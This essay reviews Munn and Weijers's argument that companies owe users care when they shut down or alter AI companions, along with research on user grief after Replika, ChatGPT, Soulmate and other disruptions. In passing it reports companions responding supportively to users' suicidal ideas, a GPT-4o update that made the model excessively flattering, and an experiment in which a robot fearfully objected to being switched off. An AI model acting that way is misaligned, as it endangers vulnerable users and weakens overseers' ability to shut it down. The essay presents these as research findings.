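# Munn and Weijers on what companies owe users when they shut down or change AI companions

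## The argument of the paper and the view of friendship behind it

AI companions are chatbots or robots that people use for friendship, romance or emotional support. More than half a billion people have downloaded one, according to Scientific American. The company behind an AI companion can change it or shut it down, and some users would then feel that they had lost a friend. Nick Munn and Dan Weijers, philosophers at the University of Waikato in New Zealand, argued in a two-page column, *Corporate responsibility for the termination of digital friends* (2021), that companies must safeguard the friendships their systems make possible, especially when they plan to profit from them. They use "digital friend" to mean an AI companion that its user regards as a friend.

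The journal AI & Society accepted the column in August 2021, put it online in January 2022 and printed it in 2023, so citations give different years. It appeared in "Curmudgeon Corner", the journal's slot for short, opinionated pieces. Munn and Weijers based their account of users on a newspaper article and posts in a Facebook group, and ran no study of their own.

Their example throughout is Replika, an app that the company Luka launched in 2017. Luka first advertised it as a mental health tool, according to 80 Level's *Replika users say they formed emotional attachments to AI chatbots*. Users chat with a character that has its own avatar and adapts to them over time. The Decoder's *Replika reveals a fundamental chatbot dilemma by censoring erotic chats* quotes Luka's slogan, which promised that Replika would be "always on your side". According to the same article, a version of OpenAI's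 language model GPT-3 generated the character's replies, and a smaller GPT-2 model later replaced it. Both models are very weak by present standards.

Munn and Weijers wrote that Replika had over 7 million users and that a Facebook group called Replika Friends had 34,000 members. The 7 million probably counted everyone who had ever signed up, since the company claimed 2 million users in 2023, 250,000 of them paying, according to Kitco's *What happens when your AI chatbot stops loving you back?* (2023). The group's membership is about 0.5% of the 7 million, and people who join such a group are not a random sample of users. Its posts are good evidence that strong attachments exist, but not of how common they are. That may be enough for the argument, since a company can owe something to a small minority of its customers.

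### The argument in steps

1. Many users regard their AI companion as a friend, sometimes their best friend, or they depend on it emotionally: they rely on it for support that they cannot readily get elsewhere.
2. Losing the companion will cause many of these users great distress. For some it will mean grief, and perhaps an existential crisis that includes suicidal thoughts.
3. The company makes the bond possible, profits from it and controls when it ends.
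4. So the company must take responsibility for safeguarding the bond.

Munn and Weijers cite no study for the second step, and they say only that its most serious part "may" happen. The third step is easier to accept. Companies promote companions as lifelong partners but can delete or alter them at will, as Hausfeld's *Rights against erasure* points out, and users have no right of recourse. Munn and Weijers add that game companies have shut down servers and destroyed avatars that players loved, giving little thought to the players' feelings unless the companies could steer them towards a new product.

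The fourth step follows from the third only with a moral principle left unstated in the column, roughly that whoever profits from a person's attachment, and has the power to end it, must take care over how it ends. A pub landlord profits from regulars whose whole social life is the pub, and few people think the landlord owes them grief counselling when it closes, but the regulars can still drink together somewhere else. Weijers and Munn drew this contrast for game servers in *Technology and Consumer Psychological Wellbeing*, a chapter published in 2024, where they said that players who met on a server can find another way to stay friends if they are warned. When a company shuts down a companion, the user loses the friend. The principle therefore looks much stronger for companies that sell companions than for companies that provide a place to meet friends.

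The only Replika incident in the column is small. In late 2020 Luka moved some features behind a paywall, and many users found that their companion would no longer hug them. The companion used to hug them in text, writing that it was sorry to hear something and adding, between asterisks, that it was hugging the user. Members of Replika Friends made clear in a long thread how much support they had drawn from this. Luka called the loss an unintended side effect of a wider set of changes.

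Munn and Weijers conclude that companies should avoid any major disruption, meaning any change by the provider that alters or ends a user's relationship with a companion. The worst is termination, the permanent end of access. A thread of upset users doesn't show how bad a termination would be, but it does show that a company can damage these relationships by accident while changing its prices. Harm that a company doesn't notice it is doing needs a different remedy from harm it does on purpose. Munn and Weijers finished the column eighteen months before Replika removed erotic roleplay in February 2023, a much better-known episode that *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026) recounts. Readers may take the column for a response to that episode because it was printed the same year.

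### Two conditions for friendship

Munn and Weijers say very little in the column about what friendship is. They observe that most definitions don't require friends to be human, and that many users would treat their own friendship with a chatbot as a counterexample to any theory that ruled it out. The second point is weak on its own, because people can be wrong about who their friends are.

Munn and Weijers developed this view in *Good friendships improve our lives. But can virtual friendships be good?* (2021), which defends friendships between humans who meet only online. They argue that friends need not share a room, as pen pals prove, or be wholly honest. A lie that protects a surprise party does not harm a friendship, but a malicious lie does, such as a house-sitter's promise to be reliable while planning a wild party in the house.

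Weijers and Munn (2022), in *Human-AI friendship*, then extended the account to machines. They set two conditions, each necessary and together sufficient:

- a preponderance of rewarding interactions, so that the rewarding ones clearly outweigh the neutral and the bad;
- mutual positive intentions, so that each party wants good things for the other and thinks it worthwhile to bring them about.

Two colleagues who wish each other well but find each other dull fail the first condition. A con artist who spends happy months with a victim before robbing them fails the second, even if the con artist feels a bit sorry afterwards. Relationships that meet both conditions are friendships, and they are stronger the more goodwill and good times they contain.

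The argument depends on reading the conditions functionally. On this reading, a state counts as an intention if it steers behaviour towards some end as an intention does, whatever the thing that has it is made of and whether or not that thing feels anything. Weijers and Munn imagine a "parenting droid" whose makers have given it the goal of a child's healthy development. It works for what is best for the child rather than simply obeying, and in their view that is all that wanting someone's good requires. They treat rewards functionally too. Replika users can rate their companion's messages, and years of high ratings would count as years of rewarding interactions for the companion. On the human side, they point to users who check how their "Rep" is feeling and delight in helping it discover new things.

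Weijers has since called this the "low-bar" definition of friendship. The bar is low enough that a fitness watch nearly meets it if the watch is designed to improve its wearer's health, records each completed goal as a success and has an owner who is fond of it.

### What the critics say is missing

The philosopher Alexis Elder asks people to choose between two lives that would feel identical from the inside. In one, a person's friends are actors who never betray them but don't care about them. In the other, the friends are real. Elder (2016) guesses that most people would pick the second life, and concludes that friendship has a value beyond the feelings it produces. Companion robots in nursing homes supply only the feelings. Elder borrows an image from Aristotle to argue that letting lonely and confused patients mistake this for friendship counterfeits something worth more than money. Elder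 limits the claim to today's robots, since a machine like the android Data in Star Trek might be a real friend. Elder also concedes that deceiving an isolated patient could sometimes be the least bad option, though there would still be something morally bad about the deception.

According to Weijers and Munn, Fröding and Peterson go further. They hold that friendship requires reciprocal admiration, which an AI can only mimic, so the best it can offer is an "as-if friendship".

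Weijers and Munn reply that friends need not have any particular feelings. Suppose Shelly and Sam both wish Charlie well, but Shelly is much more emotional. When Charlie is bereaved, Shelly may be too distraught to help, while Sam turns up. People with depersonalisation disorder can lose the feeling of love and still know that they value their families, and a theory that said they could not have friends would be harsh. On this view, feelings matter as a sign of caring intentions and behaviour.

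These cases show that a friend can feel very little. They don't show that Replika can be a friend, because Sam and the person with depersonalisation disorder plainly have beliefs and desires about the people they care for. Whether a chatbot has any is in dispute, and the functional reading settles the question only for people who already accept that reading. The disagreement with Elder is also smaller than it looks. Elder's actors have no goodwill, so they fail Weijers and Munn's second condition too. Both sides agree that an actor is no friend, but they disagree about whether a chatbot is more like the actor or more like Sam.

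Another worry is that humans and AIs are too unequal to be friends. Munn and Weijers (2023), in *Can we be friends with AI?*, reply that people with severe intellectual disabilities have real friendships with people without them, and that future AIs may match or exceed humans in the relevant abilities. This reply addresses unequal abilities but not unequal control, which matters most to the column. No human friend, disabled or not, has an owner who can rewrite their affections overnight.

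The sociologist Sherry Turkle, whom the column groups with Elder, worries more about what companions do to the people who use them. "What is at stake here is our capacity for empathy," she says in a line quoted in MediaCat's *AI companions*. She could be right even if chatbots are friends. Weijers and Munn reply in their 2024 chapter that AI friendships might just as well help people who lack good friends to make human ones, though whether they do is an empirical question.

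### Can goodwill come from a company that wants money?

Some critics say that programmed goodwill can't count, just as the goodwill of a person ordered to befriend someone can't. Weijers and Munn respond that genes and upbringing program humans too. In the 2023 paper, they also suggest that an AI's goodwill could be more certain than a human's, because its makers can leave out competing motives.

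Unlike genes, a companion's makers have a commercial interest, and they can give it motives that compete with concern for the user. Munn and Weijers acknowledge in the column that the commercial motives behind chatbots make many people doubt that they will be great friends. But a maker's profit motive doesn't settle whether the companion cares about the user. A private hospital may employ a nurse purely for profit, and the nurse may still care about the patients. The con-artist case gives a better test, which is how the companion acts when the user's good conflicts with the company's revenue. If it would encourage a lonely subscriber to spend less time with it, its goodwill is real in the functional sense. If Luka has tuned it to keep people subscribing, it aims at the user's welfare only as long as doing so makes money.

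Weijers and Munn say that Replika is "already programmed to benefit its users", but they offer no evidence of how Luka tuned it. The available evidence is mixed. Users did report steady support, but a companion can give that without wanting what is best for someone, as the parenting droid was meant to illustrate. In RNZ's *AI chatbot relationships have 'risks and benefits', experts say* (2025), Weijers described two suicides in which the user had often raised the idea first and the companion "just responds in a supportive and encouraging way". A friend who wished those people well would have argued with them. Programmed goodwill can satisfy the second condition, even when the company has a profit motive, but nobody has shown that the Replika of 2021 satisfied it.

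The first condition also has a problem. Weijers and Munn infer that users find Replika rewarding because they keep using it when they are free to stop. But the column describes many of the same users as emotionally dependent, and continued use is much weaker evidence of reward in a dependent person. Later research also gives some reason for doubt. In Aalto University's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time*, the researcher Aledavood warns against assuming that what feels good now is good for long-term wellbeing. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) raises a similar concern about the people most likely to be dependent.

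### If nobody can be friends with a chatbot

If the critics are right that people cannot be friends with AI, the first step of the argument still holds, because it requires only that users be friends with their AI companions or emotionally dependent on them. Munn and Weijers say that even the most ardent denier of human-AI friendship, after reading what users write, would have to admit that many seem emotionally dependent. Users who lose a companion can still grieve, even if the friendship was never real. If AI friendship is counterfeit, as Elder holds, the company's duty might even be heavier, since a counterfeiter surely owes something to the people left holding the false coins. Companies are also badly placed to argue that AI friendship is impossible. In January 2025, the philosophers Lott and Hasselberger found testimonials on Replika's own website, including one from a user who likened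 the chats to a close personal friendship.

Among other things, the friendship claim extends the argument to more people. Munn and Weijers mention a Replika user who is married and has several human friends, yet considers her Replika her best friend. Because she has support elsewhere, an argument based on dependence may not apply to her. But if the Replika is a friend, she still stands to lose something valuable.

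Treating companions as friends also changes what would count as a remedy. According to the column, dependent users' distress lasts "at least until alternate sources of emotional support can be found", so a company could meet a duty based on dependence by helping users find other support or weaning them off the product before closing it. But a new friend doesn't cancel the loss of an old one. If companions are friends, there is a case for continuity, the user's ability to go on with the same companion in the ways that made up the relationship. Weijers and Munn described both possibilities in 2022. If AI relationships are much worse than human ones and crowd them out, they wrote, chatbots might need regulating like unhealthy substances; if the relationships are valuable, companies may take on extra duties of care, such as warning or compensating users before a termination. Dependence alone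 supports a duty to warn, but a duty to keep the companion going relies much more on the friendship claim, which is weaker than the claim that users are dependent.

### Companions that can leave

Another objection is that a friend must be free to leave, and most AI companions cannot end a relationship with a user. Weijers (2025), in *Captive friends*, a talk at a conference in Wellington, answered it with Sartre's play *No Exit*, whose characters must share a room forever. Weijers argued that people in that position would be friends if they wished each other well and enjoyed each other's company. Being unable to leave can make a friendship bad, and critics often confuse a bad friendship with no friendship. The reply is reasonable but limited, because everyone in Sartre's room is stuck, whereas a Replika user can delete the app.

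Weijers does think the captivity can do harm. A companion that must put up with anything may encourage abuse, which makes the user a worse person, makes the relationship less rewarding, and affects how the user treats other people. Weijers proposes that policy require companions to be able to end a relationship, particularly when a user is abusive or turns out to be too young for the service. The companion should first try to correct the behaviour and address its causes, and give a warning. The break would apply only to that companion. The user could start again with another, much as a player restarts certain computer games after dying, and the company would keep its customer.

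This is an odd position for someone who had pleaded with companies to protect people from losing their digital friends. The two positions are consistent if the column is about a duty to take care over how relationships end, and most of what Munn and Weijers ask for there, especially forewarning, fits that reading. Trying to repair the friendship, then giving a warning, and only then leaving is roughly how a decent person ends a friendship. The comparison with computer games fits much less well, because according to the column a user may grieve for one particular companion, and the offer of a new one would be little comfort. Weijers grants that a vulnerable user who says the wrong thing could be harmed if the companion left, and relies on the attempt at repair and the warning to make this less likely.

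The company writes the rules under which a companion "chooses" to leave, so it could present a cost-cutting measure as the companion's own decision. A right to leave would have to depend on the user's behavior, never on the cost of serving them, or companies could use it to avoid the duty that Munn and Weijers want them to accept.

Munn and Weijers end the column by setting aside the "thorny issue" of whether terminating an advanced chatbot could violate the chatbot's own rights. *Moral Status of AI-Entities*, a reading list from the ethics centre DRZE, includes the column, although Munn and Weijers offer no argument on the question.

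## How much harm the loss of an AI companion does

Munn and Weijers relied on posts in a Facebook group when they wrote that losing a companion would cause many users great distress. Researchers have since gathered far more evidence, though much of it also comes from user groups, mostly on Reddit. Most importantly, they can now compare what users wrote before and after a company changed their companions.

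### Replika in February 2023

On 3 February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Luka to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could reach sexual content on Replika. Luka had 20 days to comply or face a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide revenue. It tightened its age checks and, without warning, removed erotic roleplay for everyone, including adults outside Italy.

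De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024) report in *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* that after the update, companions that used to flirt with their users answered "let's change the subject". Roughly half of Replika's users were in a romantic relationship with their companion, and erotic roleplay was a paid feature, so the change affected paying customers most. Users didn't know why it had happened or how long it would last. Some wrote of heartbreak and sexual rejection, and Reddit moderators posted links to suicide prevention hotlines.

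On 24 March, Luka let users return to their original companions, but only if they had signed up before 1 February. Its chief executive said that the only way to make up for the loss was to "give them their partners back exactly the way they were". Italy fined Luka €5 million in 2025, according to *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026).

De Freitas, of Harvard Business School, and his colleagues collected 12,793 posts from Replika's Reddit forums in January and February 2023 and used software to classify their mood. Users wrote about 24 positive and 23 negative posts a day before the change, and 60 positive and 141 negative posts a day after it. The researchers found no such shift in the same weeks of 2022 or after another Replika update in June 2023, so neither the season nor routine complaints about updates explain it.

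*Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?*, a review of research on relationships, reports that the distress lasted close to a month. But the posts stop at the end of February, so they can't show when it ended.

Posts that mentioned mental health problems rose from 4 to 63, or from 0.13% of all posts to 0.65%. Posts that mentioned refunds rose from 3 to 321. Many users were evidently angry as customers, whether or not they were also grieving. The software mislabelled some posts, but many of those it labelled sad did express grief over the update. Two of the researchers read 100 of them and found that 65 expressed sadness and 40 linked it to the total loss of a Replika.

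### GPT-4o and the question of notice

In August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model in ChatGPT and cut off most users' access to GPT-4o, an older model that many of them found warmer. Thousands protested under the hashtag #Keep4o. The Decoder reported that Huiqian Lai of Syracuse University analysed 1,482 of their posts and found that users mourned the model much as people mourn a dead friend. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, acknowledged the complaints, and within days the company brought the model back as an option. It later scheduled the final shutdown for 13 February 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that some users were trying to build their own version before then.

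De Freitas and colleagues compared this episode with Replika's in a 2026 paper in *Nature Human Behaviour*. They analysed 54,861 Reddit posts from the 30 days before and after each update, and Boles gives the main results:

| | Replika, February 2023 | ChatGPT, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Company publicised the update beforehand | No | Yes |
| Negative posts before the update | 13% | 20% |
| Negative posts after the update | 38% | 33% |
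| Posts about attachment-related loss that also mentioned mental health | About 20% | About 15% |

The last row isn't directly comparable to the much lower 0.65% in the earlier study, because the row covers only posts that already expressed the loss of an attachment, while the 0.65% is a share of all posts. Neither figure is the share of users who suffered.

Negative posts rose by 25 percentage points for Replika and 13 for ChatGPT. Notice may well help, which would support Munn and Weijers's plea for forewarning, but the gap between these figures doesn't establish that it does, because the two cases differ in too many other ways. Replika sells intimacy, whereas many people on ChatGPT's forum use it for work and had no companion to lose. A partner who suddenly refuses sex is also a different kind of shock from an assistant with a cooler tone. OpenAI restored the old model well within the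 30 days, while Luka took seven weeks, so the Replika figures cover only the period when users couldn't get their old companions back. Publicity for a new model is also not the same as telling people that they are about to lose the old one.

### When a companion disappears for good

Both companies eventually gave users back some of what they had lost. To study permanent loss, De Freitas and colleagues asked 120 Replika users to imagine that their Replika and other things they cared about had ceased to exist. On a 100-point scale, users' expected mourning for their Replika averaged 64, higher than for a favourite app, car, voice assistant, game character or brand. Only pets scored higher, at 75. Users expected to be about as disappointed to lose their favourite app as their Replika, but to mourn the Replika more. This is good evidence that by mourning they meant more than annoyance at losing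 a useful product.

In a separate survey of 101 users, people rated their Replika above a close friend for closeness, support and satisfaction, but below a close family member. These users were probably unusual, since they were recruited on Replika forums and felt no closer to human colleagues and acquaintances than to apps and brands. A further weakness of the mourning survey is that it recorded how people expected to feel, which people often predict poorly.

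Soulmate, another companion app, closed in September 2023, and its users had about a week to say goodbye, according to Al-Sibai in *Lonely Redditors Heartbroken When AI "Soulmate" App Suddenly Shuts Down*. Jaime Banks, who studies human-machine communication at Syracuse University, saw users discussing the closure online and got ethics approval for a study within about 24 hours. Banks asked 58 users open-ended questions in the days before and after the shutdown. Most described a complex loss that amounted to a metaphorical or literal death.

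One user, whom Scientific American's *What Are AI Chatbot Companions Doing to Our Mental Health?* calls Mike, said his heart was broken. The users Banks talked to knew that their companions were not people but said their feelings were real anyway. A few were only disappointed, according to Syracuse University. Banks worries that those who grieve may get no support because other people don't recognise their loss.

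Most of the Soulmate users coped by saving their companion's persona and recreating it on another platform, often with the companion's help. Munn and Weijers do not consider that a companion might outlast its service in this way. If the copy is convincing, a shutdown could be less harmful than they feared.

### Why a changed companion can feel like a lost one

Users often say that a companion is gone after an update, even when it keeps its name, avatar and record of past chats. De Freitas and colleagues explain this by *identity discontinuity*, the perception that the companion is no longer the same individual. Earlier psychological research found that people judge whether someone is still the same person more by their moral character and personality than by their memories, and people judge loved ones with dementia similarly. A companion that turns cold has therefore changed in the way that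 matters most to its user.

The researchers asked 320 users of various companion apps to imagine that the company had updated their companion. When the update changed nothing, mourning averaged 8 out of 100. When it made the companion cold and uninterested in spending time with them, mourning averaged 51. An option to return to the old version reduced this to 39. The same option raised mourning from 8 to 16 among people whose companion had not changed, perhaps because it made them suspect that it had.

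An update that a company's engineers regard as progress could also cause grief. In another experiment, with 302 users, some imagined a companion that could now talk to 8,000 other people at once and be in love with 600 of them. They agreed that it was technically more capable, but their mourning averaged 40, compared with 14 for users who imagined no change and 21 for those who imagined a companion that understood language better. Because the researchers assigned the scenarios at random, the experiments show that the described changes caused the different answers. They don't show how strongly or for how long people would react to a real update.

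A changed companion may be harder to get over than a vanished one. *"Death" of a Chatbot* draws on about 800 Reddit posts about AI relationships that ended or were disrupted. People who thought the loss was final tended to look back on the relationship and move on. Those who thought their companion was still intact behind the new restrictions kept trying to rescue it. One user kept feeding saved conversations into new chats, knowing that "she will glitch, and die again", and called the habit an addiction. Psychologists call it *ambiguous loss* when someone is neither fully there nor fully gone.

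Munn and Weijers treat termination as the most serious disruption. That is right if seriousness depends on how much the company takes away, but some users may suffer longer when the company leaves enough of the companion for them to keep hoping.

### Could losing a companion do some users good?

The evidence so far concerns how people feel when they lose a companion. A critic could accept all of it and still say that some of these people are better off without one.

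The best-known support for this comes from a Stanford study published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2026. Yutong Zhang, Dora Zhao and colleagues surveyed 1,131 American users of Character.AI, a service for chatting with a wide range of characters. According to the preprint, *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025), they recruited through a paid survey site, so their sample should have a smaller share of devoted fans than one drawn from a forum. Just under 12% named companionship as their main reason for using the service, but about half described their chatbots as friends, companions or romantic partners.

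Stanford HAI reports that heavier use went with higher well-being overall, but among people with few friends and relatives to confide in, heavy users had lower well-being, especially if they had come for companionship. People who were more willing to share sensitive personal information with their chatbots also tended to have lower well-being, although confiding in other humans usually goes with feeling better. Zhang compares AI companionship to a "social snack", which satisfies for a while but doesn't nourish.

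*Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed Character.AI users twice and found that sustained companionship predicted lower well-being through less contact with other people. Surveying users twice partly addresses the objection that unhappy people seek out companions, but a worsening depression could still lead someone to avoid their friends and rely on a chatbot.

Other evidence is more favourable to companions. In *Loneliness and suicide mitigation for students using GPT3-enabled chatbots*, students who used Replika reported less anxiety and a sense of support. Rose Guingrich, a psychologist at Princeton, has run a trial that assigns people who have never had a companion to use one for three weeks. She told Scientific American that the early effects were neutral to quite positive. These new users are very different from people who have confided in the same companion for years, so the findings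 of the trial and the Character.AI surveys could both be right.

Weijers and Munn discuss the overall effect in a later chapter, *AI companions: Assessing future risks and benefits to well-being* (2026). They write that a billion people may soon consider an AI their friend. At that scale, a crisis that affected only one user in a thousand would still affect a million people.

None of this settles whether losing a companion is harmful. A companion's net effect depends on how the user's life would have gone without it, whereas the harm of losing it depends on how the user fares afterwards compared with a similar person who kept theirs. Stopping a sedative overnight can be dangerous even if the drug was doing the patient no good. Similarly, a companion could make someone lonelier over two years, and losing it could still cause them a terrible month.

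One user quoted in *"Death" of a Chatbot* was a married father who had been spending more and more time with a fictional knight. He deleted the app for the sake of his family, which may have been a good choice, but then felt empty and broken. The paper also calls Character.AI's ban on open-ended chat for under-18s much needed, but reports that several users found it "absolute hell".

*Emotional Dependency and Parasocial Grief* (Alcívar Ponce, Zambrano Vélez and colleagues, 2026), a review of 14 studies, found that some users turn back to other people after a disruption. The reviewers say that existing research cannot establish causes, and call for studies that follow users over time. Many people may recover quickly and end up better off, but this hasn't been shown, and a company that ended a service on that assumption would be risking its users' health. Even if the assumption is right, it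 is a reason not to keep every companion running for ever, but it doesn't excuse ending one carelessly.

### The warning about suicidal thoughts

Munn and Weijers's warning about existential crises has some direct support. De Freitas and colleagues measured mourning with two questions, one of which was whether life would have less meaning without the Replika, and users scored high on the two combined.

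The evidence on suicidal thoughts is weaker. Moderators were concerned enough to post hotline numbers in 2023, and some users wrote about suicide after updates. But the 15% to 20% of loss posts counted as mentioning mental health include those with words such as "depressed" and "can't cope", so the share that mentioned suicide is almost certainly smaller. People also write "I want to die" without meaning it, and the researchers analysed the wording of posts rather than clinical assessments. Alcívar Ponce and colleagues note that the wider literature also relies largely on what users say about themselves online.

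Many of these users were already struggling. Aalto University reports that Replika users' posts contained more signs of loneliness, depression and suicidal thoughts than those of comparison groups. This makes it harder to blame any one person's crisis on an update, but a company that shuts down a companion should still expect some of its users to be at risk already. The best-known suicide linked to a companion, that of a fourteen-year-old Character.AI user, followed months of intensive use, not the companion's removal.

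The warning is therefore sound about what can happen to some users, but neither it nor the later research shows how often this happens.

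## What companies should do before, during and after a change

Munn and Weijers want companies to accept a responsibility to give users "information and assistance", and they offer four examples:

- clear statements of the risks of using the service as a friend;
- clear and timely communication about interruptions and the possible effects of updates;
- reasonable forewarning of major changes and of termination;
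- information about grief support services.

All four are duties to inform. Despite the word "assistance", the examples only require companies to tell users things. Munn and Weijers say companies should avoid major disruptions, but they don't ask for a promise of continuity, so a company could fulfil all four duties and still delete all its companions.

### What each duty would take

Companies need to warn users about risks before they become attached, because users warned later can only learn what they stand to lose. Knox, Bradford and colleagues (2025), in *Harmful Traits of AI Companions*, recommend telling users at that early stage that the product may one day end. A plain sentence on the sign-up screen would be enough. Reminding users that the companion isn't human would not be a substitute, since the Soulmate users Banks studied already knew that and grieved anyway.

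Munn and Weijers leave open how prominent the warning should be and whether a company's advertising may contradict it. Yang, Ma and colleagues (2025) report in *I don't Want You to Die* that makers of companion robots for children use phrases like "always patient, always present". A line in the terms of service would do little to counter a slogan like that. The parent is also the one who reads the warning, rather than the child who grieves for the robot.

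A company can't tell users about an update's effects unless it knows what those effects are. Luka didn't foresee that its new paywall would stop companions from hugging people. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o excessively flattering, then withdrew it within days and acknowledged that such personality changes could distress people. The duty to tell users therefore does little unless companies also test how updates affect relationships, and Munn and Weijers don't mention such testing. *"Death" of a Chatbot* proposes an impact assessment before each major update, in which the company works out how users are likely to interpret the change.

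Companies should also make clear in the announcement whether the change is permanent, because people who think they can recover their companion tend to keep trying. The announcement has to come before the change. On Chai, a companion app, users discovered some new limits when these interrupted their chats, and explanations came later in places like Reddit comments.

"Reasonable" notice is a vague standard. Soulmate's users got about a week and users of another app, Dot, got a month, but Munn and Weijers give no way to tell whether either was enough. One approach is to base the notice period on what users need to do before the change. A week is probably enough to save some chats and say goodbye, but hardly enough to find a therapist. Children and people who use a companion for their mental health may need longer.

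A company that finds its companion encouraging self-harm should fix the problem that day, without notice, and explain afterwards. Many safety changes are less urgent, and a company can phase them in. For example, Character.AI announced in October 2025 that it would end open-ended chat for under-18s by late November, and it first limited them to two hours a day.

Providing information about grief support is the cheapest of the four duties, since a list of hotlines costs almost nothing. The company has to send it while it can still reach users, because the app can't display a link after it shuts down. The value of this information also depends on whether suitable services exist and will take this kind of grief seriously.

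For chatbots that offer mental health care, a list of hotlines seems inadequate. Kelly, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence DIsContinuation Effects (AI-DICE)*, compare the abrupt end of such a chatbot to therapy that ends badly and leaves the patient feeling abandoned. A good therapist prepares a patient for the end of treatment rather than only giving them a phone number on the last day.

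### Evidence from 30 disruptions

The broadest evidence on whether any of this helps comes from *Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), which compiled 30 disruptions that occurred on 19 platforms between February 2023 and May 2026. Eleven ended a service or withdrew a particular character or model. The others ranged from message limits to stricter content filters.

In 20 of the 30 cases, the company gave users no adequate notice of what would change and when. In 22, it offered no transition support, meaning practical help such as chat export, temporary access to the old version, refunds, a farewell conversation or mental-health resources. Telling users about grief support counts, but an explanation or an apology doesn't.

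These figures may make companies look worse than they are. The researchers included a change only if it had provoked a documented negative reaction or cut off users' access altogether. If a company handled a change so well that nobody complained, that change wouldn't be on the list unless users had lost access.

For 19 of the disruptions, the researchers collected about 7.1 million Reddit posts and comments from the platforms' own forums, covering 90 days before each change to 14 days after it. Software labelled each one for signs of anxiety, stress, depression, loneliness and suicidal thoughts, and scored the emotional tone of language associated with grief.

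The researchers then used the 90 days before each change to estimate each measure's existing trend. They adjusted for the mood on three forums about films, mental health and Amazon's Alexa, which the change shouldn't have affected. They estimated the change's immediate effect from the jump that remained on the day it happened, and also estimated whether the measure drifted back over the next two weeks. They pooled the events to check whether the jump was larger when a company had given no notice or no help.

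| Immediate change in the odds that a post shows the sign | Best estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Anxiety, average disruption | +10.1% | +0.3% to +20.6% |
| Stress, average disruption | +5.8% | +0.2% to +11.9% |
| Suicidal expression, average disruption | +11.5% | −1.2% to +25.3% |
| Loneliness, extra rise without transition support | +49.2% | +7.2% to +108% |
| Suicidal expression, extra rise when users lost something that sustained the relationship | +45.6% | +10.2% to +90.9% |

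If 2 in 100 posts had expressed suicidal thoughts before a disruption, an 11.5% rise in the odds would make it about 2.2 in 100. The intervals are very wide. The odds of loneliness without transition support could be slightly higher or could be double, and the average rise in suicidal expression might be zero.

The extra loneliness also faded, by about 3.8% a day. At that rate, the gap between users who got help and those who didn't would close in roughly ten days. Transition support may therefore spare people a bad week or so without changing how they feel a month later, but the data don't cover enough time to tell.

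Surprisingly, the researchers found no clear immediate effect of poor communication on any measure. The one result they kept was that the odds of depressive language later rose by about 1.4% a day relative to disruptions that companies had announced properly, though the interval for that estimate includes zero.

This is weak evidence against Munn and Weijers's four duties, which are all about communication. With only nineteen events, it is hard to separate the effect of notice from the effects of everything else a company did. The researchers scored notice only as adequate or not, so Soulmate's one week of notice counts the same as a much longer warning. They also used a single date for each disruption. If users start grieving at the announcement, some of their distress falls in the "before" period, and the researchers can't tell from their model whether notice reduced the distress or just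 brought it forward. The data are also observational, so something else that happened in the same week could explain part of any jump in distress.

Kim, Choi and colleagues (2026) avoided most of these problems by running an experiment, reported in *No Time to Say Goodbye*. People whose immersive interaction with an AI ended after a warning felt less loss than people whose interaction ended suddenly. The warning reduced feelings of loss by 1.55 standard deviations among people with a strong sense of a relationship with the AI, and by 0.81 among the others. Psychologists usually call any effect above 0.8 large. The warning had no negative commercial impact.

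The end of an interaction in an experiment is a much smaller event than the loss of a companion of several years, so the benefit of forewarning could be quite different in real shutdowns. Still, forewarning is easy to give and probably helps, and Munn and Weijers are right to ask for it. But they leave out two factors that seem to matter at least as much. In the Reddit data, worse immediate reactions were most consistently associated with changes that took away something that had sustained the relationship, followed by a lack of practical help.

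### Four disruptions compared

The four cases in the table below are Replika's removal of erotic roleplay and the shutdowns of Soulmate, the Moxie robot and Dot.

Moxie was a robot about a foot tall that the company Embodied designed for children aged five to ten, including neurodivergent children. Embodied shut down after a funding round collapsed. It sent parents a letter to help them explain the loss, and it released OpenMoxie, a project meant to preserve the robot's basic functions without the company's servers.

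The two founders of Dot, a companion app, decided in 2025 to stop working together. Wilkins reports in *AI Companion App Shuts Down Amid Controversy* that the founders told users that many of them would lose "a friend, confidante, and companion" and gave them a month to say goodbye and save their chat logs.

| | Replika, 2023 | Soulmate, 2023 | Moxie | Dot, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated the risks at the start | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
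| Explained the change clearly | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Forewarning | None | About a week | Some | A month |
| Grief support | None from the company | None from the company | Letter for parents | Not reported |
| Other transition support | None at first; old version back after seven weeks | None | OpenMoxie | Chat export |

"Not reported" means that no such step appears in the published accounts, though the company may still have taken one. The top row is still significant because everything these companies are known to have done for their users came at the end, when the users were already attached.

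Dot has the best record of the four, but nobody has measured how its users coped, so the scores in the table reflect only what the companies did. A good score can also hide large problems, as Moxie's case shows. Do and colleagues count Moxie as having both adequate notice and transition support, but Yang and colleagues dismiss OpenMoxie as damage control because it came at the last minute with little support, and installing it took technical skill that most families lack.

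A saved conversation can be a keepsake, and *"Death" of a Chatbot* recommends letting users export their chats in open, readable formats because this can help them make sense of what they have lost. But it can also encourage endless attempts to revive the companion. Export is probably still worth offering, since users who don't want the file can ignore it, but a company shouldn't suggest that the file is the companion.

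### The case against continuity

Munn and Weijers want companies to avoid major disruptions, but a critic could reply that users sometimes need them. A companion that never changes or ends may keep a dependent person dependent. It may also be dangerous, and users who love it may stop the company from fixing it.

The worry about safety is serious. Half of the 30 disruptions Do and colleagues studied were made for safety or regulatory reasons, and a strict duty of continuity would have counted against all of those changes. Some had little to do with users' welfare, such as Character.AI's removal of characters after copyright claims, but others were meant to protect children.

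Knox and colleagues describe an *empathic shutdown problem*, in which people may refuse to switch off an AI they believe to be dangerous because they feel for it. In an experiment they cite, people who heard a small robot object fearfully to being switched off left it on more often than people who didn't, and many gave compassion as a reason. Something similar may already have happened on a large scale. OpenAI brought GPT-4o back after users protested in August 2025, four months after it had withdrawn an update that made the model too flattering.

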